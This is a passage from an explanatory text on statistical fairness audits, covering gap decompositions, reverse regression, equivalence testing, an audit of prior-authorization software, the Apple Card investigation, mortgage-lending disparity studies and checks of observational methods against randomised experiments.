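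A third proposal, by the economist David Neumark, uses the average pay of everyone with the same covariates. The analyst then never has to guess what men would earn in a job that hardly any man holds, but unequal pay can look much smaller than it is. Suppose a firm has two equally large jobs, one 90% male and the other 90% female, and pays every woman $5 an hour less than the men in the same job. Average pay is only 50 cents below men's pay in the mostly male job, and only 50 cents above women's pay in the mostly female job. The analyst would count $1.80 as unexplained and attribute the other $3.20 to the jobs that women hold.

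Flachaire and Picard prove that if the pay gap is the same for everyone, this reference always gives a smaller unexplained part than the other standard ones. This needn't be true if the gap varies from person to person. They advise analysts who use this reference not to control for anything that is correlated with sex but irrelevant to what people should earn.

The choice of reference can change the sign of a component. For example, if women earn more than men at low levels of experience and less at high levels, the unexplained part may favour women when the analyst averages over women and favour men when the analyst averages over men.

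Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in 139 subsets of data on intensive care patients. In one subset, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. With the women's equation as the reference, differences in condition on admission added 2.1 points to men's mortality. With the men's equation, those differences reduced it by 0.7 points. The second figure was within sampling error of zero, so the two results conflict less than their signs suggest.

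With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant, so a more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both references, which seems sensible for matched audits too.

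### Why the unexplained part is neither a floor nor a ceiling

The unexplained part of a gap isn't necessarily the most or the least that discrimination could account for, as the $4 in the pay example shows. Some people read it as the most, reasoning that better data would explain more of the gap, while others read it as the least, reasoning that some of the covariates already reflect discrimination.

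The remaining $4 gap could be larger or smaller than the amount due to unequal pay for the same work. If men work more night shifts, and the resulting bonuses add $3 to their average pay but aren't recorded separately, then unequal pay accounts for only $1. If instead women have better unrecorded skills that should earn them $3 more, then they lose $7 to unequal pay.

The explained part can also contain discrimination. Suppose two of the four years of experience that women lack are due to managers laying off women first in every downturn. At men's rates, those two years are worth $2. If the whole $4 unexplained part is also discrimination, then discrimination accounts for $6 of the original $8 gap.

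Women's smaller raises for experience are ambiguous too. The company may value a woman's year of work less than a man's, or a part-time year may count as a full one in the records.

### How far covariates and methods move the gender pay gap

In *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) compared several ways of adjusting the American gender pay gap, using data from 1990 to 2019 from a long-running survey of families. The usual adjustment controls for summaries of a person's career, such as years of experience, schooling, industry and one of 21 broad occupations. They also controlled for each person's full sequence of jobs.

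There are too many possible careers to match people on each one, so Vafa and colleagues used CAREER, a model from their earlier work, trained on about 24 million CVs to predict people's next jobs. It condenses each career into a list of numbers. This list could leave out something that matters little for predicting pay but differs between women and men, which would cause omitted-variable bias. The researchers tried three ways of retraining the model to avoid this.

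| What they held equal | Method | Women's wages as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 77.5% |
| Career summaries | Linear regression | 88.6% |
| Career summaries and full job history | Retraining in turn on wages and on sex | 90.4% |
| Career summaries and full job history | Retraining on wages and sex together | 90.7% |
| Career summaries and full job history | Retraining on the difference between men's and women's wages | 93.4% |

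The remaining gap is 11.4% with the usual covariates and between 6.6% and 9.6% with full histories. The three methods that use full histories differ from one another by up to three percentage points, which is more than two of them differ from the usual adjustment. The standard error of each adjusted estimate is about 0.1 points because it accounts for the sampling of people but not for the choice or retraining of the model. A reader who saw only one estimate and its standard error would greatly overestimate its precision.

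Vafa and colleagues prefer the 93.4% estimate because the method behind it did best on a test of how well it captured wage differences. But its lead over the method that gave 90.4% was within sampling error, so the test doesn't clearly show which estimate is right.

The histories also capture differences that the usual covariates miss. For example, managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians earn more than other managers, and 83% of them are men. An analysis that omits this history attributes part of their higher pay to being male. But adjusting for it treats the route from engineering into management as a reason for higher pay, even if women faced barriers along the way. The smaller gap therefore isn't a better estimate of total discrimination, and Vafa and colleagues don't present it as a causal effect.

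Detailed histories also make overlap harder to achieve, because the better the covariates predict sex, the fewer women and men are comparable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy of predictions of a worker's sex rose from 0.14 with a basic regression to 0.51 with full histories. Vafa and colleagues dropped anyone whose estimated probability of being a woman was below 1% or above 99%, and found similar results with other cut-offs.

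*On the sensitivity of wage gap decompositions* reports a similar pattern in another American survey. The sizes of the explained and unexplained parts were generally unstable across five methods, and the unexplained part shrank when the analysis included people's past characteristics as well as their current ones.

### Comparing in the other direction

Matched audits usually hold qualifications equal and compare pay. An auditor can also hold pay equal and compare qualifications, a method called reverse regression. If an employer underpays women, an auditor might expect women to be better qualified than men with the same pay.

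Conway and Roberts (1983), in *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination*, compared men and women in both directions, using data on 274 employees of a Chicago bank. Men earned about 16% more than women with the same recorded education, experience and age. But men and women with the same salary had nearly equal qualifications. In terms of pay, this second result implies an advantage for men of only about 3%.

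*Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) reports that in the 1960 US census, White men had higher incomes than non-White men at each level of education and more education at each level of income.

This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical company where men average 60 points on an index of qualifications and $60,000 in pay, while women average 50 points and $50,000. Within each sex, people who score 10 points above the average for their sex earn only $5,000 more than its average pay, and people who earn $10,000 above that average score only 5 points higher.

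- At 55 points, men earn $57,500 on average and women earn $52,500.
- At $55,000, men average 57.5 points and women average 52.5.

Women earn less than equally qualified men, and they are also less qualified than equally paid men. As in Lord's paradox, people matched on one measure tend towards their own group's average on the other. The same figures fit very different companies:

| How recorded qualifications relate to pay | Effect of being a woman on pay |
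|---|---|
| The company pays for recorded qualifications and for other things unrelated to sex | −$5,000 |
| The records measure productivity with error, and pay follows productivity loosely | None |
| The records measure productivity with even more error, and pay follows productivity exactly | +$10,000 |

Goldberger worked out the errors for a model in which a single recorded qualification measures the true one imperfectly:

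- Ordinary comparison: α + (1 − r) × βμ
- Reverse comparison: α − [(1 − s) / s] × βμ

α is the true pay advantage of being a man, β is the pay for each point of true qualification, and μ is how many points higher men's average qualification is than women's. The reliability of the records is r, and s is the share of the variation in pay within each sex that true qualifications explain. In the table's middle row, α is zero, r and s are both 0.5, β is $1,000 and μ is 10. Men then appear to be paid $5,000 more than women in the ordinary comparison and $10,000 less in the reverse comparison.

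In this model the true advantage lies between the two estimates, but Goldberger shows that this isn't a general rule. If recorded qualifications directly determine pay, and whatever else the employer considers is unrelated to sex, the ordinary comparison is correct and the reverse one is too low. If there are several qualifications and the records of each contain errors, both estimates can be too high. In one of his examples the true advantage is 1, and the estimates are 2.33 and 1.27.

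He found only one kind of model in which reverse regression is right. In that model, each recorded qualification is a noisy sign of a single underlying productivity, and pay follows that productivity exactly. An auditor can partly test the model, because it implies that each qualification, used alone, should give the same estimate of the pay advantage.

Goldberger's tentative calculations for a national survey of 4,542 people clearly rejected the model for both sex and race. In *Employment Discrimination*, Green and Ferber (1984) applied a similar test to faculty salaries at a large university and got 11 estimates that were statistically inconsistent with one another. The bank data passed the test, but only 37 of the employees were women, so the test had little chance of detecting a problem.

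*Wage discrimination*, a later defence of reverse regression, reasonably replies that choosing either direction of regression, including the ordinary one, means choosing assumptions about how employers set pay. Conway and Roberts also argued on ethical grounds that the qualifications of equally paid people are a legitimate measure of fairness in themselves, whatever process produced the salaries.

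An auditor who has compared the pay of equally qualified men and women can therefore learn more by also comparing the qualifications of equally paid men and women. If women earn less in the first comparison and are better qualified in the second, random errors in the records are a less likely explanation. If the two comparisons disagree, the result depends on assumptions about pay-setting that the auditor should state. An employer can't refute a pay gap just by showing that there is no gap in the second comparison, because that comparison often understates discrimination when men have higher average qualifications. Hull (2015) adds in a set of teaching notes, *14.662 Recitation 10*, that neither comparison is reliable if women and men differ in unrecorded productivity.

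### When the gap isn't significant

A non-significant gap shows only that the data are compatible with no gap, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. Auditors often report it as evidence of equal treatment. This makes weak audits more likely to report equal treatment, because the fewer people an auditor examines, the less likely the auditor is to find a significant difference. Matching makes this worse by discarding people, as it did in the opioid audit.

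Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that any gap is small. Before looking at the outcomes, the auditor states a tolerance δ, the largest gap that would not matter. The auditor concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and +δ. The table applies a tolerance of 5 percentage points to four invented audits.

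| Estimated gap | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Conclusion with a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −1 to 3 | No | Any gap is small enough to ignore |
| 4 points | −3 to 11 | No | Inconclusive |
| 2 points | 1 to 3 | Yes | There is a gap, but it is small enough to ignore |
| 8 points | 6 to 10 | Yes | The gap is too large to ignore |

A significance test doesn't distinguish between the first two audits, although only the first gives good evidence against a large gap. Choosing the tolerance requires a judgement about harm, which statistics can't supply. Equivalence testing also accounts only for chance, not for unrecorded factors.

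### Anterior's audit of its own system

Anterior is an American company whose software helps health insurers with prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The software recommends either approving a request or passing it to a person for further review, and never recommends a denial. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited the software on 7,166 requests that trained nurses had also reviewed, in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*.

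They compared error rates instead of approval rates because medical needs differ between groups. They counted an error when the software disagreed with the nurse. They set the tolerance at 5 percentage points, which they describe as the smallest difference that matters in this work. They also adjusted for the insurer's guideline, to compare requests under the same medical rules, and for one other patient characteristic at a time.

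| Groups compared | Error rates | Largest difference within the 95% interval | Largest difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8% and 6.3% | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 5.9% and 5.7% | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Non-White and White | 6.7% and 7.3% | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |

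The first three comparisons pass. For race, the unadjusted interval just fits within the tolerance, but all three adjusted intervals extend beyond it. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call this result inconclusive. The records gave no race for 87% of patients and identified only 164 as non-White, and the software made about 11 errors on their requests. A significance test would have had only about a 51% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. With error rates near 6%, an auditor who wants a margin of about ±2 points needs roughly 1,100 people in each group.

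A tolerance of 5 points is generous when the usual error rate is 6%. The error rate could be 6% for one group and nearly 11% for another, and the system would still pass a large enough audit. The results for sex and age exclude differences of more than about 2 points, which is better than this standard requires. The result for socioeconomic status is less reassuring, since a difference of 3 points would be half the usual error rate.

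The audit can't rule out some other kinds of unfairness. About half of the errors were approvals that the nurse wouldn't have given, and the rest were unnecessary referrals for further review, which can delay a patient's care. The published comparisons combine the two, so the total error rates could be equal even if the software wrongly approved more men and unnecessarily referred more women.

Selvaraj and colleagues also acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may be biased. Software that copied a biased nurse perfectly would have an error rate of zero for every group. The audit is therefore fairly good evidence that the software agrees with nurses about equally often for women and men, but not that women and men get equally fair decisions.

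### The Apple Card investigation

Complaints about Apple Card in 2019 led New York's financial regulator to investigate Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 applicants in New York. The regulator found that women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the regulator, and in each case the bank gave reasons such as credit scores, debt and missed payments.

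Chance is a minor concern with so many applicants. If half were women and the bank approved half of all applications, the 95% interval around a gap in approval rates would be about ±0.3 percentage points. Unrecorded factors are also less of a concern than usual, because the bank used a statistical model and the regulator had its underwriting data. The investigation is therefore good evidence against a large difference in how the bank treated women and men with the same credit records.

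It is harder to say how small a difference the investigation ruled out, because the regulator published no estimates, intervals or tolerance. "Similar" could mean within half a point or within five. The published account also doesn't list the covariates or specify whether the regression covered credit limits, which were the subject of the best-known complaints, or only approvals.

The finding also shows little about how credit records affect women. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that spouses who shared their finances often had different records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. It acknowledged that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination. If the regression held these characteristics equal, as the regulator's wording suggests, it could have hidden a disparity they caused, just as matching on diplomas hid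 the effect of the diploma rule. The couples who complained thought that spouses were comparable because they shared their assets. The regulator's finding is about women and men with similar individual credit records, so it doesn't contradict the couples' claim that the bank gave spouses very different limits.

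## What happened when the missing information became available?

For more than 30 years, American mortgage lenders have objected that audits of their decisions lack important data. Researchers have since obtained much of that data, so we can check how wrong the earlier audits were. Most of these audits used regression instead of matching, but regression also depends on ignorability.

### The Boston Fed study

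The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive to the government. The reports for 1990 were the first to include each applicant's race and the lender's decision. They showed that lenders turned down Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants. Lenders replied that the reports left out credit histories, debts and other things they consider, and that these explained the difference (Boston Fed, 2020).

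Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information for *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992). They asked 131 lenders for 38 further facts about every Black and Hispanic applicant in the Boston area and each of 3,300 randomly sampled White applicants. They chose not to match the two groups, because matching would have required them to decide in advance which characteristics caused rejections.

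Lenders had turned down 28% of the 722 minority applicants in the final sample and 10% of the 2,340 White applicants. The lenders' objection was largely correct. About 31% of the minority applicants had a poor credit history, compared with 17% of the White applicants, and the minority applicants also had less wealth and made smaller down payments. Adjusting for these and other differences reduced the ratio of the two denial rates from 2.7 to 1.6. Munnell and colleagues estimated that minority applicants with the same characteristics as White applicants would have been denied 17% of the time, compared with 11% for White applicants. The new data accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gap, leaving about 6 percentage points unexplained.

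Minority applicants with flawless records had a 97% chance of approval. But fewer than 20% of all applicants had flawless records, and lenders had a lot of discretion over the rest. For example, they could accept high debts from someone with good career prospects, or a late payment from someone with a convincing explanation. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders overlooked flaws more readily for White applicants. Applicants' explanations could also be a hidden factor, since 38 extra facts can't cover everything an applicant tells a loan officer.

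Critics claimed that the study still omitted variables, used the wrong model, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Browne replied in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?* that race still affected decisions after the analysis accounted for the strongest critics' concerns. But in 1998 the economist Glenn Harrison argued that the disparity disappears when the analysis includes other variables.

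A lender can hold minority applicants to a higher standard and still see more defaults among those it approves, which weakens the argument about foreclosures. That argument assumes that minority borrowers approved under a higher standard should default less often. Suppose a lender accepts White applicants with up to a 6% risk of default and minority applicants with only up to a 5% risk. If most of the White borrowers have a 1% risk and most of the minority borrowers have a 4% risk, the minority borrowers will default more often despite the stricter limit.

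### The Markup's audit

For almost three decades, the public data lacked most of what the Boston economists had collected. A law passed after the 2008 financial crisis then required lenders to report more about each applicant. Martinez (2021), in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, used the new data in an investigation for The Markup, an American news organisation. Lenders had criticised Martinez's earlier investigation for lacking debt-to-income ratios, loan-to-value ratios and credit scores. The first two were now public, but the government still withheld credit scores to protect applicants' privacy.

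The Markup analysed 2.4 million applications from 2019 for home-purchase loans without government insurance. Its regression controlled for 16 characteristics besides race, including income, debt, loan size and the type of lender. In that regression, Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be turned down as similar White applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

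These figures are odds ratios, so they somewhat overstate the ratio of the probabilities. If lenders turn down 10% of White applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 implies that they turn down 16.7% of similar Black applicants, which is 1.67 times the rate for White applicants.

Martinez also reports that, at most levels of debt, lenders approved White applicants who earned under $100,000 more often than Black applicants who earned more than that. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because income alone is a poor guide to whether an applicant can afford a loan. People with lower incomes usually buy cheaper homes. In the Boston data, the White applicants whom lenders turned down had a median income of $4,471 a month, only slightly less than the $4,666 median for those they approved.

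Lenders' trade groups replied that the analysis lacked credit scores and credit histories and left out government-insured loans, which many people with lower scores use. In a separate statement, the Mortgage Bankers Association said that regulators don't consider disparities in the HMDA data sufficient to judge fair lending.

After two of the three variables the industry had asked for became available, its criticism relied largely on the absence of the third, credit scores. The omission was serious, because among applicants for loans of this kind, the median score was about 35 points lower for Black than for White applicants. The Markup acknowledged the omission and noted that the federal consumer finance regulator, which has the scores, still found higher denial rates for people of colour at equal scores. The Markup couldn't estimate how much of the disparity it had found would remain after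 controlling for credit scores.

### What the confidential data showed

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, three economists in the Federal Reserve System, had access to the scores. For *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), they used the confidential HMDA data for 2018 and 2019, which cover nearly 10 million suitable applications.

The data also include the recommendation of an automated underwriting system, a program that estimates a loan's risk. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, which buy or insure most American mortgages, each provide one. Lenders don't have to follow the recommendation. They turned down about 7% of the applicants the software accepted and approved about 40% of those it didn't.

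The table shows the gap in denial rates, in percentage points, between each minority group and White applicants. Each row after the first adds to the factors held equal in the row above, and all of these rows also hold the loan programme and loan purpose equal.

| What Bhutta and colleagues held equal | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
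| Income, loan amount, presence of a co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Same factors, but only applications that went through the software | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| The software's recommendation | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

An auditor with only the older public data would have put the Black–White gap at 8.4 points, about four times the final figure. Adding credit scores alone cut the gap by 3.4 points, although how much each factor seems to explain depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. Lenders were right that the missing data mattered a great deal, but as in Boston, a gap remained after the data were included.

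Adjusting made the gap larger for Asian applicants. They had higher average incomes than White applicants, so the raw figures probably understated the gap between people in similar financial positions.

The *Journal of Finance* version (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) also reports residual gaps of 1 to 2 points. The 1996 version of the Boston study found a gap of about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the change to better compliance with fair-lending laws. Missing covariates are an unlikely explanation, because the Boston economists recorded more about each applicant and still found a larger gap. But the older study covered one city and far fewer kinds of loan, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress precisely.

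### Race-blind software as a check on hidden factors

Bhutta and colleagues then asked whether hidden factors could explain the last 1 to 2 points. Their main tool was the underwriting software, which can't use race or neighbourhood but does use some facts that the HMDA data omit, such as cash reserves and the number of overdue accounts. Its recommendation can be written as

recommendation = g(X, u)

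where X stands for the factors in the HMDA data and u for those the researchers can't see. If two groups have the same X and the software still rejects one of them more often, the groups must differ in u.

This gives auditors something they rarely have, which is a decision-maker whose own treatment of race is known to be neutral. If the recorded covariates were sufficient, the adjusted racial gap in the software's recommendations would be zero. With the same applications and the same covariates, Bhutta and colleagues found these gaps relative to White applicants:

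| Group | Adjusted gap in the software's rejections | Adjusted gap in lenders' denials |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Hispanic applicants | 0.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Asian applicants | 0.2 points | 1.5 points |

An auditor who didn't know how the software worked might therefore have accused it of discriminating against Black applicants. The covariates were good enough to give the right answer for Hispanic applicants but not for Black applicants. This is direct evidence that Black and White applicants who looked similar in the data, even with credit scores included, differed in ways the data didn't record.

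Although the software is neutral, it relies on information that people enter. If loan officers took less trouble to document Black applicants' savings, the software would treat those applicants as riskier. Bhutta and colleagues checked for a similar problem with income and found that lenders were no more likely to understate the incomes of minority borrowers, but the check covered only people who got a loan.

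The final gap of 2.0 points is already between applicants with the same recommendation, so it would be wrong to subtract the software's 1.5 points from it. Hidden factors could still affect the gap if lenders have stricter requirements than the software. For example, the software might accept one applicant with savings worth two months of payments and another with six, while a lender requires three. If Black applicants more often have savings below three months, the lender will turn them down more often without considering race.

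To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was, using only its decisions about White applicants. The unexplained Black–White gap was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the most lenient third. Black applicants to strict lenders didn't look riskier than those to lenient lenders. Strict lenders' loans also had fewer missed payments than other loans with similar recorded risk, so the lenders' requirements apparently reduced risk. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that hidden risk factors explain at least part of the remaining gap.

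But discrimination could produce much the same pattern. If every lender were about a fifth more likely to turn down a Black applicant than an identical White one, a lender that turns down 5% of White applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that turns down 20% would have a gap of 4 points. The reported figures are close to this. Combining them with the overall White denial rate of 8% suggests that lenient lenders turned down roughly 4.5% of comparable White applicants and strict lenders roughly 17.6%, so the unexplained gaps were about 16% and 22% of those rates. The correlation between strictness and the gap is therefore weaker evidence for hidden risk than the software's own recommendations.

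The software provides no such evidence for Hispanic and Asian applicants, whose gaps in its recommendations were close to zero. Lenders most often attributed these groups' unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Those may be genuine problems that the software has no data on. But they may also result from unequal help with paperwork, in which case an incomplete application is a mediator of discrimination, not a confounder. In a survey of successful borrowers, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays, which is some evidence of unequal help in their case.

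The software's recommendations also help test whether prejudice caused the unexplained gaps in lenders' decisions. Those gaps were slightly larger in places where people made more racist Google searches, but the gaps in the software's recommendations were larger there too, so the pattern could come from hidden financial differences between places.

### How large is the remaining gap?

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, studied the same two years of confidential data at the federal agency that regulates national banks. Their estimates are fairly close to those of Bhutta and colleagues, but they describe the remaining disparities as economically meaningful, while Bhutta and colleagues emphasise how small a part discrimination plays.

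For standard 30-year home-purchase loans, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found these differences between Black and White applicants:

| What they held equal | Black–White gap in denials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4 points |
| Credit score, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, each with a straight-line effect | 4.8 points |
| The same three factors, in narrow bands | 3.2 points |
| Every combination of those bands | 3.2 points |
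| The same combinations and the lender | 2.7 points |

The second and third rows use the same three covariates, but the estimates differ by a third. Lenders don't respond to these factors linearly. Denials rise sharply when an applicant's debt payments exceed half their income, and the largest buyers of mortgages required a credit score of at least 620. A simple regression doesn't capture these thresholds, so part of their effect is counted as an effect of race. An auditor who has the right covariates can therefore still adjust for them badly.

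The final gap of 2.7 points is much smaller than the original 8.4, but it is about half the 5.3% denial rate for White applicants for these loans. A Black applicant with the same three characteristics at the same lender was therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be turned down as a White applicant. Bhutta and colleagues found a gap of 2.0 points in their broader sample, about a quarter of the 8% denial rate for White applicants, and a gap of 1.5 points for the most similar group of loans. They also adjusted for income, location and the software's recommendation, which probably explains much of the difference between the studies.

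Lewis-Faupel and Tenev left out some covariates deliberately. They omitted location, for instance, because only some lenders vary their prices by it, and they worried that adjusting for it would absorb differences more closely related to race. They present their estimates as an upper limit on the market-wide effect of discrimination in lending. This reading is fairly plausible for Black applicants, because the evidence from the software suggests that the hidden factors made them look riskier, but it is less convincing for Hispanic and Asian applicants. An unexplained gap isn't generally an upper limit. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev also calculated that a hidden factor as influential as the credit score wouldn't eliminate the Black–White gap, but one twice as influential would.

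Both studies could miss discrimination before the application. Lenders usually check a person's credit first and may discourage some people from applying. Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of credit checks with the number of applications and found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minorities more than White borrowers. Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than White borrowers to go on to apply, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less likely. The credit-check data covered only people who already had a mortgage, so they don't show what happened to first-time buyers.

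### Equal treatment at the same credit score

An analysis that holds credit scores equal tests whether lenders treat people with the same score alike. It can't show whether the score measures ability to repay equally well for each group, or whether lenders give it the right weight, so none of these results shows that credit scores are fair. Bhutta and colleagues state that their study covers disparate treatment, not disparate impact.

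New York's regulator acknowledged in the Apple Card investigation that credit histories often reflect past discrimination. A low score that reflects this discrimination may still correctly predict that the person is less likely to repay.

Scores can also leave out good behaviour. Fannie Mae's software didn't use rent payments during the years of the study, so paying rent on time for a decade didn't improve a tenant's result. Omissions like this matter more to groups with fewer homeowners. Bhutta and colleagues also cite research by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson on noise in credit records. When records are less informative about a group, lenders have more trouble identifying the members who would repay.

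To judge whether the score is fair, an auditor would need to know how well it predicts repayment in each group, including among people lenders rejected. This may matter more than the residual gap, because adding credit scores removed 3.4 points from the Black–White gap and 2.0 points remained at the end. If part of the penalty for a low score is unjustified, some of those 3.4 points are a disparate impact that the adjustment concealed, as with the diploma rule.

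The same applies to lenders' extra requirements. They may reduce losses, but Bhutta and colleagues doubt they are always justified when the government bears most of the default risk.

### Tests against randomised experiments

The race-blind software allowed a check because its direct response to race was known to be zero. Randomised experiments allow a similar check for other causes. The researcher treats the experimental result as correct, then tries to reproduce it by comparing people who weren't randomly assigned.

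The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known test in 1986. An American programme had given work experience to disadvantaged people chosen at random, so its effect on their earnings was known. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and applied the usual statistical adjustments. Many of the estimates were far from the experimental result, and they varied widely with the method and the survey.

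In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came much closer by matching part of the same data on propensity scores. Other researchers then found that this success depended on which participants the analyst included. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) repeated the exercise with modern methods, following a 2025 reassessment by Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu. With one survey as the comparison group, four methods gave effects between about $1,100 and $2,400, near the experimental figure of $1,761. With the other survey, the experimental figure was $1,775, but propensity score matching implied that the programme had reduced earnings by about $1,300. The other three methods gave gains of around $1,000, with wide intervals that included the experimental figure.

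Much of the problem is a lack of overlap. Few people in the surveys resembled the participants, so the estimates depended on a small number of comparisons.

Brett Gordon and colleagues ran much larger tests in advertising, using 15 randomised experiments on Facebook in a 2019 study and 663 in a 2023 study. They compared people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't, and checked the results against the experiments. The estimates were often badly wrong and usually too high, despite detailed data on each user. People who spend more time online are more likely both to see an advertisement and to buy something, and the data didn't fully capture such differences.

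### One data set, two outcomes

Young and Dillon had an especially clean test because Microsoft released a new Windows feature in two ways at the same time. It switched the feature on for randomly selected computers in one sample, while users in another, very similar sample could choose to switch it on. Those who chose it used their computers more. Young and Dillon measured general performance and the specific event that the feature was meant to affect, but Microsoft kept the details of both measures secret.

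They first removed the computers with too little overlap, about a third of the sample. They then tried five methods, including linear regression, propensity score matching and a "doubly robust" method. The doubly robust method combines a model of who adopts the feature with a model of the outcome, and it works if either model is correct.

For general performance, all five methods agreed with the experiment to within their margins of error. But when Young and Dillon skipped the first step and kept all the computers, only the doubly robust method's margin of error still included the experimental result. When they used machine learning models with badly chosen settings, even that method did no better than an unadjusted comparison.

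No method worked for the targeted outcome. In the experiment, the feature reduced the chance of the event by 43%, while the best methods estimated a 54% reduction, hardly better than an unadjusted comparison. Young and Dillon suspect that an unrecorded factor affected both the event and the decision to switch the feature on. If the feature were a battery saver, for example, people with failing batteries would be especially likely to switch it on.

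The usual checks of overlap and balance couldn't have distinguished the successful analysis from the failed one, because both used the same computers and covariates. Similarly, an auditor might have enough data to study loan approvals but not interest rates, and a good balance table wouldn't show this.

The only warning sign was that, among computers with the feature, the covariates predicted the targeted event barely better than chance, which suggests that they missed its main causes. But poor prediction doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong, because the covariates also explained only about 13% of the variation in general performance, where the estimates were right. In a sensitivity analysis, the wrong estimate appeared much more robust than the right one.

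Every method still correctly found that the feature greatly reduced the targeted event, with an error of about a quarter of the true effect. An auditor who finds a very large gap may likewise be right that there is discrimination but wrong about its size. The residual gaps in mortgage lending are only 1 to 3 points, so a much smaller error could overturn a finding of discrimination there.

### Why the tests carry over only partly to race and sex

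All of these experiments concern something that a person or company can assign, such as a place in a training program, an advertisement or a software feature. Nobody can assign race or sex, so there is no experimental result to check an estimate of their total effects against. A method that works well for job training may work badly for race, and the auditor would have no way to find out.

The covariates also differ in whether the cause being studied could have affected them. Young and Dillon could use records of how people had used their computers before the experiment, which the feature couldn't have changed. But a credit score, like the degrees in the hiring audit, may be partly an effect of race, so matching on it can give the wrong answer about race's total effect.

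The hidden differences also arise for different reasons. People choose training or software partly because of what they expect to gain, which is a common source of bias in these tests. Applicants don't choose their race, so this bias is absent. But differences in wealth, schooling and employment between racial groups have built up over generations, and listing and recording them all is harder than recording why someone turned on a Windows feature.

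The failures in these tests are more informative for fairness audits than the successes. They confirm with real data that large samples and modern methods can't make up for a missing factor, whatever attribute is being studied. A success shows that the covariates were sufficient for one treatment and one outcome, which is little evidence about whether a loan file is sufficient for studying racial disparities. The practical lessons about overlap and flexible models also apply to audits, as the effect of credit-score thresholds on the mortgage estimates illustrates.

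The tests are most relevant to the effect of perceived race on a particular decision, because researchers can randomise what a decision-maker perceives. In a 2016 experiment, Andrew Hanson and colleagues sent mortgage lenders requests for information under different names, and lenders were less likely to reply when the name suggested the sender was Black. That result could serve as a benchmark for an audit of replies to enquiries. A benchmark for approvals would be much harder to obtain, because a full application requires a real person's credit record and proof of income.

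## How strong would an unrecorded factor have to be to change the finding?

Most auditors have no experiment or race-blind software to check their estimates against. They can still use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. The calculation can't show whether such a factor exists, but it lets auditors and their critics debate something more specific than whether the data are complete.

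Some auditors use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a different exercise. In the audit of Anterior's software, Selvaraj and colleagues use the term for repeating the comparison with one recorded covariate at a time. This can show whether the choice among recorded covariates matters, but it can't show anything about unrecorded ones.

The idea goes back to the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain how much more lung cancer smokers had, which they thought implausible. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, report that researchers have since found a genetic variant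 that affects both smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher suggested. But two copies of it multiply the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7, which is too little to explain the link.

### Rosenbaum's Γ

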